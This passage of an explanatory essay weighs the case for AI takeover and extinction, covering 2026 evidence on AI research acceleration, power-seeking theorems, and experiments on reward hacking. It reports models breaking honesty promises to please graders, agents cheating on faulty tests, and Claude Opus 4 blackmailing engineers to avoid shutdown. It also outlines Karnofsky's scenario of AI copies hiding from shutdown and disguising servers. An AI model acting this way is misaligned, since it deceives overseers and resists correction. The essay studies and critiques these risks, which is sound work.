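Progress could also slow if research lacks something that better software cannot supply, such as the computing power needed to run experiments. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software improvements alone could not cause an explosion if experiments had to grow in step with the largest models. It is unclear whether experiments would have to grow this way, because researchers can already extrapolate from some very small ones.

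Data could run short as well. The supply of internet text is on track to grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, developers have got round this with reinforcement learning on answers that a computer can check. Much of AI research also allows quick checks, because an agent can change a training program and measure whether it runs faster. In biology, feedback from the real world is slower and more expensive. An intelligence explosion might therefore produce systems that are extraordinarily good at AI research but much less capable in laboratory biology.

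Human work is harder to assess. If a researcher spends half the week coding and half on other things, and every project needs both in fixed proportions, even instant coding would only double the number of finished projects. In a July analysis, METR (2026), a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, applied similar reasoning to an eightfold rise in code output at Anthropic and found two possible explanations. AI may have made coding at least 23 times as fast, with researchers shifting time to other work because extra code was of little use without more of that work. Or AI may have sped up coding by less, and extra code was more valuable. Code output would rise eightfold either way, so it is a poor measure of how much research has sped up.

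AI research could speed up substantially before it is fully automated. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company for overlooking this possibility.

### The evidence of 2026

The best-known evidence on the pace of AI progress is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that a model has a given chance of completing, usually 50%. METR uses more than one hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays professionals to attempt most of them. It then runs each AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to task length. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent with a two-hour horizon does not necessarily work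 for two hours.

Between 2019 and early 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months, and steady exponential growth fitted the data much better than a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The pace has since increased, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a doubling time of about 129 days for the period after 2023, with a 95% interval from 104 to 158. But one increase does not show that the pace will keep rising. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of spending on compute.

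The time horizon is becoming less useful for checking such predictions. Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added in February 2026, has a horizon of about 12 hours, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Cheating is another problem. Metavert reports that reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours illegitimate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) concludes that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Ord points out that even an infinite horizon would only mean perfect reliability on the kind of task METR uses.

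More direct evidence of the feedback loop comes from Anthropic, which gave METR access to internal data and staff from August to October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the assessors would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index shows a 1.9-fold speed-up since October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the assessors as confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they attribute about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI but call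 that number very uncertain.

The public could not have seen this from released models alone. The blogger thezvi explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the released models were consistent with a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise unchanged progress. The unreleased models made that interpretation much harder to defend.

METR itself lists many of the assessment's weaknesses. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work. Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow, which would make recent progress look faster by comparison. But some growth rates have risen again recently, and further automation could push them higher. In informal polls, employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but the assessors treated this as very weak evidence. They saw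 no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, though they are not confident about this because their view of the bottlenecks changed several times as they learned more.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check but argues that the details would show others how to go faster. That worry is reasonable if the acceleration is real, but the redactions also mean that the public has to trust a small group of assessors on a very important question.

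Anthropic's earlier account was more modest. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported in August that the company thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but had not yet doubled its speed. METR later judged that Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

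Evidence about other companies is much thinner. According to Chan and colleagues, Google reports using AI to some degree in nearly all its coding, technical design and generation of research ideas, and OpenAI reports using it in practically every part of the company. Neither statement includes a figure for how much AI speeds up research. Chan and colleagues call the companies' voluntary reporting of such indicators incomplete and uneven.

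This is good evidence of acceleration at one leading company, but little evidence either way about its rivals. The acceleration falls well short of an explosion. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, although AI working fully autonomously may soon contribute more.

### The sceptics' case

A year earlier, sceptics could say that nobody had seen anything of the kind. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argued that experiments in self-improvement had produced modest gains for a cycle or two and then levelled off, and that human researchers had made every major breakthrough. He also pointed out that annual spending on research and development had grown from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, had fallen from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025.

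The MMLU figures prove little, because scores cannot exceed 100% and gains have to shrink as models approach it. El Louadi's claim that progress showed no sign of acceleration is also out of date, given METR's findings. His narrower claim has held up better, since no AI system is yet known to have improved itself over many cycles without human researchers.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish progress in AI methods from the spread of useful applications through the economy, which they expect to take decades. Factories took about that long to benefit from electric motors, because owners had to reorganise their buildings and the way people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be especially slow where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine. On this view, AI capabilities could rise rapidly while regulation,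 training and habit kept most of the world changing at its usual speed.

Recent spending suggests that adoption is not slow everywhere. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. But customers may be buying AI without reorganising their work around it. Even in programming, where adoption has gone furthest, the benefits are hard to measure. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, describes how METR's controlled trial ran into trouble because developers would no longer work without AI. He adds that the speed of individual programmers is weak evidence of whether whole teams deliver better software.

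Slow diffusion is least likely to help inside AI companies, where an explosion would begin. An AI company can use a new model in its own research as soon as the model works, without waiting for customers or hospital regulators. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits to more than 80% between January 2025 and May 2026. Between March and August 2026, the share of research and development that AI finished by itself, with only broad human supervision, rose from 1% to 26%.

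Narayanan and Kapoor may therefore be right that AI will spread slowly through law firms and hospitals, but wrong about when a dangerous system could exist. Slow diffusion would protect people only if such a system had to be widely deployed before it could do great harm. It might well need factories, laboratories or supply chains to do that, and those remain slow. Chan and colleagues themselves accept that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology very much, because physical experiments take time and specialised materials need supply chains.

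### Why speed bears on survival

Many safeguards take time, and AI can speed up only some of them. METR spent 11 weeks on its assessment of Anthropic. If AI progress became ten times as fast, models would gain about two years' worth of present progress during such an assessment, and its conclusions would describe systems the company had long since replaced. Chan and colleagues also warn that as people do less of the research, they could lose the expertise they need to notice a fault. Skilled employees might still read the results but would know less about how they were produced.

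Institutions have a similar problem when AI speeds up a threat more than the defence against it. AI might help to design both a virus and a vaccine in an afternoon. The virus would then spread on its own, while people would have to manufacture the vaccine, transport it and inject it one person at a time. Computer security is more balanced, since software can find and repair weaknesses about as quickly as other software can exploit them.

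Faster progress also gives people fewer chances to learn from small disasters. Ord argues that larger jumps in capability between models could keep society from seeing what moderately powerful systems do wrong. Suppose a company releases a new model every four months. At ten times today's pace, each model would be more than three years of present progress ahead of the last. A fault that would have caused an embarrassing accident in an intermediate model might first appear in a system that nobody could stop.

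One company or country could also pull far ahead of the rest. Suppose software doubles in quality every 4.5 months and the leader is 4.5 months ahead of its nearest rival. The leader's software is then twice as good. If both start improving their software ten times as fast and the lead is still 4.5 months, the leader is ten doublings ahead, and its software is about a thousand times as good. Chan and colleagues fear that a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one this way, and that rivals who saw it coming might attack first. The gap would be smaller if ideas leaked or companies published them, but the followers would then go faster too. McCandlish gives that risk as a reason for the redactions.

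Automated research might make people safer if it sped up work on safety as much as work on capability. Ord expects it to favour capability, because deliberation inside companies and society's ability to understand and respond would not speed up as much. That balance could change if companies devoted much more of their automated research to safety.

### Slow catastrophes and harmless explosions

Extinction does not require an intelligence explosion. Even with a λ of 0.8, where each doubling takes longer than the last, software improves a thousandfold in about seven and a half years. If developers had not learned by then how to give AI systems safe goals, the slower pace would only have delayed the danger. A misaligned system that helped to build its successors could also pass on its goals to them, however fast or slow progress was. Marginalisation could happen through gradual gains alone.

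An explosion would not be enough to cause extinction, either. If A measures efficiency, an explosion in A could make present abilities extremely cheap to use. That would still be dangerous, since millions of cheap systems can do things that a few expensive ones cannot, but it would not automatically produce a superintelligence. Gains in ability might also be confined to subjects such as mathematics and programming, where computers can check the answers. And a system that became superintelligent in a month might have no goal that conflicted with human survival.

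## Why an AI system might act against its makers

Rapid gains in capability would threaten people much less if the resulting systems reliably shared their makers' aims. The second step in the case for extinction by takeover, that some systems would act against people, depends on three premises.

1. Training does not reliably produce the goals that developers intend.
2. Agents with most goals gain from having resources and from not being stopped.
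3. People stand in the way of both.

A goal here is an outcome that a system steers towards in many different situations. A system can have a goal without having feelings or disliking anyone. Readers can take "the system wants X" to mean "the system tends to choose whatever leads to X".

### Goals that nobody chose

The orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence and goals can vary independently. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* illustrates it with a brilliant machine that wants only to make paperclips, to dance the Macarena or to reshape the Earth into a tetrahedron. The reasoning behind the thesis is that knowing how to bring about a result doesn't determine whether to aim for it. A chess program that can find the best move can also find the worst one, and only a small change to the program determines which it plays. If the thesis is true, developers can't count on a system becoming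 kinder as it becomes more intelligent.

But the thesis is only that bad goals are possible. Gallow notes that a system trained for a particular task seems more likely to want to do that task than to want any of the countless alternatives. So the first premise needs an argument about training.

Yudkowsky and Soares offer an argument based on evolution. Natural selection favoured human ancestors only for leaving descendants, but it produced creatures with tastes that had usually led to that result, such as a liking for sweet food and for sex. When people later gained new options, they invented calorie-free sweeteners and contraceptives. Nobody who knew only the rule of natural selection could have predicted either. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI training to work in a similar way. A system would acquire preferences that happened to go with high reward during training, and these would no longer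 match the developers' wishes once the system had options it never had in training.

Small AI systems have learned goals their designers did not intend. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. During training, an agent that valued keys for their own sake would have behaved much like one that valued only open chests, so both would have earned similar rewards.

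Thorstad doubts that such mistakes would get worse as systems become more capable. A simple game-playing agent is trained on a very small part of the world, while a language model is trained on text about nearly everything people care about. He told GPT-4o, by then an old model, to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. Its answer was no, with sensible moral reasons.

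That answer is good evidence that the model knows what people would object to, but much weaker evidence about what a system would do, because a system can know a value without acting on it. People understand what natural selection favoured, and they use contraception anyway. Thorstad's argument about degree is stronger. A system that cared slightly too much about whether people drink green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it. The argument for takeover requires goals so far from the intended ones that the system would accept permanently disempowering humanity to achieve them. According to Thorstad, no known case of a goal going wrong in training comes close to that.

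The comparison with evolution also has limits. Natural selection works without foresight or inspection, whereas developers test and retrain their models. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a public version of a document for Anthropic's staff, describes most current language models as "pretty well aligned", though, as the title suggests, its writer does not expect this to continue without a lot more work.

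### Why different goals could lead to the same behaviour

Suppose training produces a goal nobody chose, and nobody knows what it is. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, we could still predict some of the system's behaviour, because some means are useful for nearly every goal.

An agent with no instinct for survival may still avoid being switched off, because the outcome it values most is probably a different one. In a small example, the agent has to choose between two branches. The left branch leads to one final state, being switched off. The right branch leads to a room with three doors, each of which opens onto a different final state, and the agent can choose its door. We don't know how much the agent values each of the four states, so we draw the four values at random from the same distribution. Each state is then equally likely to be the agent's favourite. Three of the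 four are on the right, so the agent goes right with a probability of 3/4. If the room had a thousand doors, the probability would be about 99.9%.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; final version 2021) turned this idea into a theorem about Markov decision processes, a standard model in reinforcement learning. Such a process has a finite number of states, actions that move the agent between states (possibly at random), and a reward function that gives each state a number. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible over time. A discount rate γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

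They define the power of a state s as

POWER(s) = (1−γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from s. R(s) is the reward for being in s at the start, which the formula subtracts because the agent can no longer change it. The average covers all the reward functions the agent might have, weighted by their probabilities, and the factor at the front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. In the example, if rewards are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, being switched off has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. The room with three doors has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

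The theorem holds even if the rewards are not random. Suppose we shuffle the numbers in any reward function among the states. Four different numbers can go in four places in 24 ways, and in 18 of these the highest number is on the right. Turner and colleagues proved a general version. Roughly, if the options on one branch include a relabelled copy of all the options on the other, then at least as many shuffles favour the larger branch as favour the smaller one. It follows that under most shuffles, an agent that maximises its average reward over the long run does best by avoiding any particular final state, provided it can reach enough others, and shutdown is often a final state.

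One example comes from the video game Pac-Man, in a position where moving left means immediate death and the other moves keep thousands of possible futures open. Staying alive is therefore optimal for most reward functions, even though most of them look nothing like the game's real scoring system.

Turner and colleagues also conjecture that optimal agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of everyone else. They acknowledge that their results cover only optimal policies in finite environments. Even superhuman systems are rarely optimal, and real systems see only part of their surroundings. A sequel by Turner and Tadepalli, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), extends the result beyond optimal policies to many "retargetable" decision procedures, which can be redirected towards a different outcome by changing some setting, such as the goal. Neither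 paper establishes which goals training will produce.

### How far the theorem reaches

The most damaging objection is that training does not shuffle an AI's values. Thorstad imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. He values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. If we swap the numbers, he becomes a robber. If we add blackmail and murder to the list, most ways of shuffling his values favour some crime. Yet it would be strange to call him lucky not to be a criminal, because his values came from his upbringing and character, which did not make every arrangement equally likely. Training is likewise meant to produce particular values. It may fail, but the theorem does not show how often or in which direction.

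Turner and colleagues note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but say it may still be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. That may be true, but showing it would require studying training, because counting the ways rewards can be shuffled does not establish it.

The count also depends on how we divide the world into states. Thorstad proposes replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless ones, which he calls Dreamland, where an agent can do things like count sheep but can never leave. If the left branch in the example above had four harmless final states instead of one, the probability that it contained the agent's favourite would be 4/7, or about 57%. The same reasoning would then predict that most agents choose the harmless branch. A sensible agent would presumably value four such similar states almost equally,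 but in that case counting states is a poor way to predict its behaviour.

Gallow grants, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligence's desires are random, and still finds much less convergence than Bostrom claimed. In a one-off choice between two actions, random desires are just as likely to favour either one. The example with the doors is different because the agent can choose a door later, and the larger branch's advantage comes entirely from that later choice. If chance chose the door instead, the larger branch would be worth the average of its three values, and the agent would be equally likely to go either way (for any symmetric distribution).

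Gallow finds that, in longer sequences of decisions, an agent with random desires would lean towards actions that leave less to chance, keep its desires as they are, and allow it more choices later. None of these is the same as a tendency to survive or gather resources. For example, suppose an agent can either take a safe option that ends the game or play a round of Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Other things being equal, Gallow's agent would be more likely to play, because many more possible plans begin that way.

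Killing people would not obviously give a system more choices either, since dealing with other thinking agents tends to require more decisions. Gallow adds that an action can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. Someone asked to pick a number up to a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably pick neither.

Even the tendency to preserve goals is disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals, because an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it and so is not failing to pursue anything it wants.

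In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the thesis. He treats power as the range of probabilities that an agent can give to different outcomes. If one position lets an agent do everything that another does, and more, an agent with random goals will more likely than not choose it. If the position widens the range in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent is almost certain to choose it.

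Most real choices, however, involve trade-offs. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. Position A lets an agent rule out one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. Position B lets it make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. An agent that is happy with anything except one particular outcome is certain to succeed in position A, but succeeds only five times in six in position B. An agent that wants only one particular outcome succeeds a third of the time in A and half the time in B. Neither position is better for agents in general. Tarsney proves that because of cases like this, no ranking of every possible position by power could reliably predict what agents with unknown goals would do.

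He makes an exception for absolute or near-absolute power. The ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty would help with almost any goal, so an agent with a good chance of gaining it would be tempted to try, unless the attempt required large sacrifices or the agent's prospects were already excellent. The thesis predicts much less in a crowded world where even the strongest agent cannot hope for such power. Whether a system would try to take over therefore depends partly on whether it could, which makes the second and third steps of the takeover argument less separate than they look. A system might behave well for years because it had no realistic chance of success, and its record would be a poor guide to what it would do if that changed.

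How much an agent wants power also matters. Thorstad would find money useful for many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Cappelen and colleagues similarly note that countries may seek power without trying to destroy every rival, perhaps because they place some value on foreigners' welfare. Thorstad says the argument requires "catastrophic goal pursuit", meaning that many intelligent agents would pursue something to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's six-premise case for existential risk relies on instrumental convergence, and Thorstad argues that nobody has yet established a version strong enough to support it. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, thinks that Bostrom's version also needs an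 account of what it means for an action to promote a goal.

Finally, people might not stand in a system's way. They control the off switches and use land, electricity and chips that it might want, but one agent's power does not always come at another's expense. In an example of Tarsney's, a group of friends orders a pizza, and each is so deferential that anyone who suggested a topping would get it, so each has absolute power over the pizza. They become rivals only if they want different toppings and refuse to give way. The third premise therefore depends a good deal on the first. A system with roughly the goals its makers intended would have little reason to treat them as an obstacle, but one with very different goals might have a lot. Turner and colleagues say they do not yet formally understand when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others.

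Instrumental convergence is therefore a reason to worry about systems that already have badly wrong goals and a good chance of success, but it gives us little reason to expect wrong goals in the first place. To judge how likely wrong goals are, we have to look at what training does to real models.

### Models that follow the grader

In reinforcement learning, a grader (often a program) scores each attempt at a task. Developers want the model to learn to do the task well, but it might instead learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. The two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Similarly, a program for diagnosing pneumonia can look accurate while it is recognising which hospital took the X-ray.

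In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI found a way to tell such models apart. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and training manuals. One copy's documents said that the grader preferred one thing and that users, or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies the same tasks and measured how differently they behaved. If each copy did what its documents said the grader preferred, the model cared more about the grader than about the other party.

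The researchers deliberately made many of the invented preferences trivial, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in a program, so that the model would have no other reason to prefer one choice. They also checked the method on models they had trained to please a particular party. On short programming tasks, it identified the right party each time.

They then applied the method to OpenAI's o3 at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. In one test, the model could complete a task only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. Late in the run, it broke the promise 87% of the time if its documents said that the grader rewarded completing the task, and 9% if they said that the grader rewarded honesty. At an earlier stage, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap had grown from 16 percentage points to 78. In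 a separate experiment on gpt-oss-120b, another OpenAI model, the grader's preferences shifted behaviour by an average of 33 points, and by 86 points in a version that had learned to cheat on tests.

This is fairly direct evidence for the first premise. No developer wanted a model whose honesty depended on what it predicted a grader would reward, yet that dependence grew during the training that made the model more capable. Højmark and colleagues expect the problem to get worse, because aiming for what the grader rewards works well across many kinds of task, and a model that does this can score as highly as one that does what its developers intend. Training on a wider range of tasks therefore might not remove the problem.

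The experiment has clear limits, however. These versions of o3 had no safety training, which any released model would have, and nearly all the tests involved programming. The strength of the trend varied across tests. Training on the documents may also have had unintended effects. In the early version, both sets of documents made the model break its promise much less often than before, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty in general.

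Such a model isn't hostile to its developers. When it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise 91% of the time. The worry is that it would lose its incentive to behave well when there is no grader or the grader makes mistakes.

### Cheating that spreads

Other misbehaviour seems to depend less on a model's learned goals than on its recent input. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on 20,111 agents, using six leading models. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was faulty and would reject correct code. An agent could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or cheat by writing code just to pass the faulty test, which its instructions forbade.

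When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams whose members could read a record of one another's work, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced most of the increase to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid gave the same sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. When team agents worked without that sentence, 4 of 68 cheated.

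Once a teammate's cheat appeared in the record as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too. In one experiment, an AI reviewer caught 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing one in the record, nearly always labelled as rejected. When an honest agent gave a warning before the cheat had been accepted, 20% of agents cheated, compared with 82% when the same warning came after an acceptance.

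Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of all agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds.

These results would surprise anyone who had tested the agents only one at a time. They also make it hard to believe that the agents were pursuing a hidden goal, since one sentence about how the tests worked would not usually create a settled aim. The habit did carry over to a new problem within the same conversation. Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference almost disappeared (39% against 32%). In the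 large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

Vaid gives two likely explanations. Other agents may take the accepted cheat as permission, and it also shows them a method that works. Both explanations fit a model that goes along too readily with its surroundings and has no plan of its own. Such a model is still dangerous if companies deploy thousands of copies together, because one copy's failure can spread to others.

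The models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, and it never cheated. So capable agents do not inevitably behave this way. But Vaid tested only one Anthropic model and only programming tasks, and the first cheat was planted in most of the experiments.

Agents also cheat without a teammate's example. Højmark and colleagues describe METR's pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in which the model used its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's hidden tests. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same scaffolding. So a leading developer can still produce a model that cheats often, and outside testers can detect it. But a model may cheat on a test only to pass it, so the cheating does not show that the model had any larger aim.

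### Whether better training carries over

The behaviour that most resembles instrumental convergence appeared in an earlier study by Anthropic. In fictional scenarios, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's post *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 did this up to 96% of the time. The theory predicts that AI systems will try to avoid shutdown. But language models are also trained on a great deal of fiction in which AI systems behave this way, so they may have been continuing a familiar story.

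Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to train the behaviour away in a way that would also work in other situations. They first tried the simplest approach, which was to train the model on good responses to situations like those in the test. *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, a summary of the work, reports that this reduced blackmail only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to 3% when the same responses included the ethical reasoning behind the decision.

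The researchers then wrote examples less like the test, in which a human user, rather than the model, faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. About 3 million tokens of these examples (a token is a word or a piece of one) worked as well as 85 million tokens of examples that closely resembled the test. The model also did better on a separate assessment of its behaviour. Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the original test.

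This encouraging result supports Thorstad's view that a language model's broad understanding of ethics can be put to use. If training had taught the model only to recognise one trap, advice about other people's problems should not have helped. The result also counts against the strongest reading of Yudkowsky and Soares, in which developers have hardly any influence over the preferences training produces.

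Højmark's results may warrant caution, because a model that had merely learned what its assessors like would also get a perfect score. The separate assessment makes this explanation less likely, since its situations differed from those in training. But it was still an assessment, and a model might treat anything that looks like one the same way.

Højmark and colleagues cite some preliminary evidence for this worry. Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that their alignment training carried over significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders during training. Kutasov and colleagues found that some kinds of training carry over much better than others. Together, the two results suggest that developers can sometimes produce the dispositions they want but can't yet rely on them in situations they haven't tested.

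### The distance from cheating to takeover

This behaviour is very different from a wish to overthrow people. The o3 models followed a grader's supposed preferences, even in their choice of quotation marks. Vaid's agents behaved as if their goal was to get their code to pass. Even the models that resorted to blackmail were trying to avoid being shut down in a fictional scenario, and nothing suggests that they had plans for humanity.

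To attempt a takeover, a system would need an aim that lasted beyond its current task and stayed much the same across situations. That aim would have to outweigh everything else the system had learned to care about, including rules against harming people. The system would also have to conclude that people were an obstacle and that acting against them was worth the risk. A tendency to cheat on programming tests is weak evidence that a system meets any of these conditions, because it could cheat without having a larger aim.

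Højmark and colleagues suggest that, in the limit, a reward-seeking model might try to take control of the process that gives it reward. A system that cared about its future scores, and had a good chance of securing them for ever, would have a reason to stop people from interfering. The experiments on o3 measured whose preferences the model followed during a task, but did not test whether it cared about reward it might get after the task ended. Højmark and colleagues also distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other aim, for example by avoiding changes to itself, but their measurements cannot tell the two apart.

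## Whether an AI system could defeat or kill everyone

An AI system with badly wrong goals would threaten humanity only if it could win a conflict with humans. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2022 on his blog Cold Takes that AI systems could defeat all of humanity combined, by which he meant kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. In 2025 a team at RAND, an American research organisation, asked whether AI could kill every person, which is a higher bar than causing civilisation to collapse.

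Someone could believe that AI could defeat humanity, as Karnofsky describes, but not cause human extinction, which RAND studied. A side usually loses a war when it can no longer resist or no longer wants to, long before most of its people are dead. To cause extinction, the winner would have to reach everyone else too, including people on remote islands who never fought.

### Winning by numbers

Karnofsky supposes that AI systems are working together to overthrow humanity, whatever their motives. He thinks they could win even if each were no more capable than a skilled person working remotely, because there would be so many of them. The danger therefore doesn't depend on the powers Bostrom had imagined for a superintelligence, which could break into computers everywhere, manipulate people and invent weapons that no army could resist.

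His numbers come from the difference between the cost of training a model and the cost of running it. Developers train a model once, at enormous expense, and can then use the same chips to run many copies. The number of copies they could run for a year is

copies = training computation ÷ (computation per second for one copy × seconds in a year)

Suppose training takes 10^30 operations and running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so each copy uses about 3 × 10^21 operations a year, and the computation used for training could run roughly 300 million copies for a year. Karnofsky's own estimate, based on a report by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, is several hundred million copies for a system built around 2036. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn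 money to rent more chips and find ways to use chips more efficiently, so he thinks their number could quickly reach billions.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. If training took only 10^26 operations and each copy needed the same computing power to run, there would be about 30,000 copies, which is the workforce of one large company. There might therefore be far fewer of the first human-level systems than Karnofsky supposes, and making more copies would take money, chips and time.

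Karnofsky thinks these systems could be dangerous even without bodies, because they could hire people, operate robots remotely and make money by trading or research. He compares them to a huge population of highly skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He thinks most people would worry about such an attack.

Karnofsky accepts that people's ability to turn off servers would make a takeover harder, but he expects a large population of AI systems to find somewhere safe from shutdown. Human allies might rent property and servers for them, or the systems might make a company's servers appear to be doing ordinary work. If such a base grew strong enough, governments might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today. He expects some warning signs, but notes that revolutions also have warning signs and can still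 spread quickly once people see a chance of success.

### What numbers do not provide

Karnofsky admits that these details are speculative. His argument doesn't depend on any one of them, but it requires the AI systems to be numerous, hostile and united. He assumes that they are hostile and united, and much of a sceptic's disagreement would be with those two assumptions.

Even a united population of AI systems would face physical limits. People own the land, mines, factories and weapons, so the systems would have to buy, steal or build what they needed. They would also have to test their inventions. Suppose a new machine needs ten tests, each test takes three months, and the design of each depends on the result of the one before. The testing would take two and a half years however many engineers worked on it. Better theory might reduce the number of tests, and simulations might replace some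 of them, but the accuracy of simulations is limited by the measurements they are based on.

Meanwhile, people could be getting better at stopping such an attempt. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a gap between what AI systems can do and the combined ability of developers, governments and technical safeguards to understand, monitor and interrupt them. The gap widens if AI capability improves faster than this ability, but people might still have enough control for a long time. A gap that stays the same may already be too large. Neither AI capability nor the ability to control it has an agreed unit of measurement, so nobody can use the gap to calculate when people would lose control.

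Rivalry between AI systems might also protect people, much as rivalry between states can keep any one of them from dominating. Karnofsky replies that a balance of power would not help if the AI systems had different goals from people and joined forces. But systems whose goals differ from people's can also have different goals from each other. If one aimed to make paperclips and the other to get high test scores, they would compete for the same chips, and either might do better by exposing the other than by helping it.

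Copies of a single model are more worrying, because they have the same weights and probably the same faults. But copies with the same fault need not be working together, and the cheating that spread among Vaid's agents showed no sign of a shared plan.

People would also have the help of any AI systems that stayed loyal. If 1% of 300 million copies turned against people and the rest kept working for them, the loyal copies would outnumber the rebels 99 to 1. Karnofsky is probably right that people would be in serious trouble if nearly all the systems rebelled together. The chance of that depends on how often training goes wrong and whether it goes wrong in the same way everywhere.

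### RAND's study of extinction

Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who led the RAND study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He, an engineer and a mathematician hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They asked only whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and examined how it might exploit nuclear weapons, pathogens and climate change.

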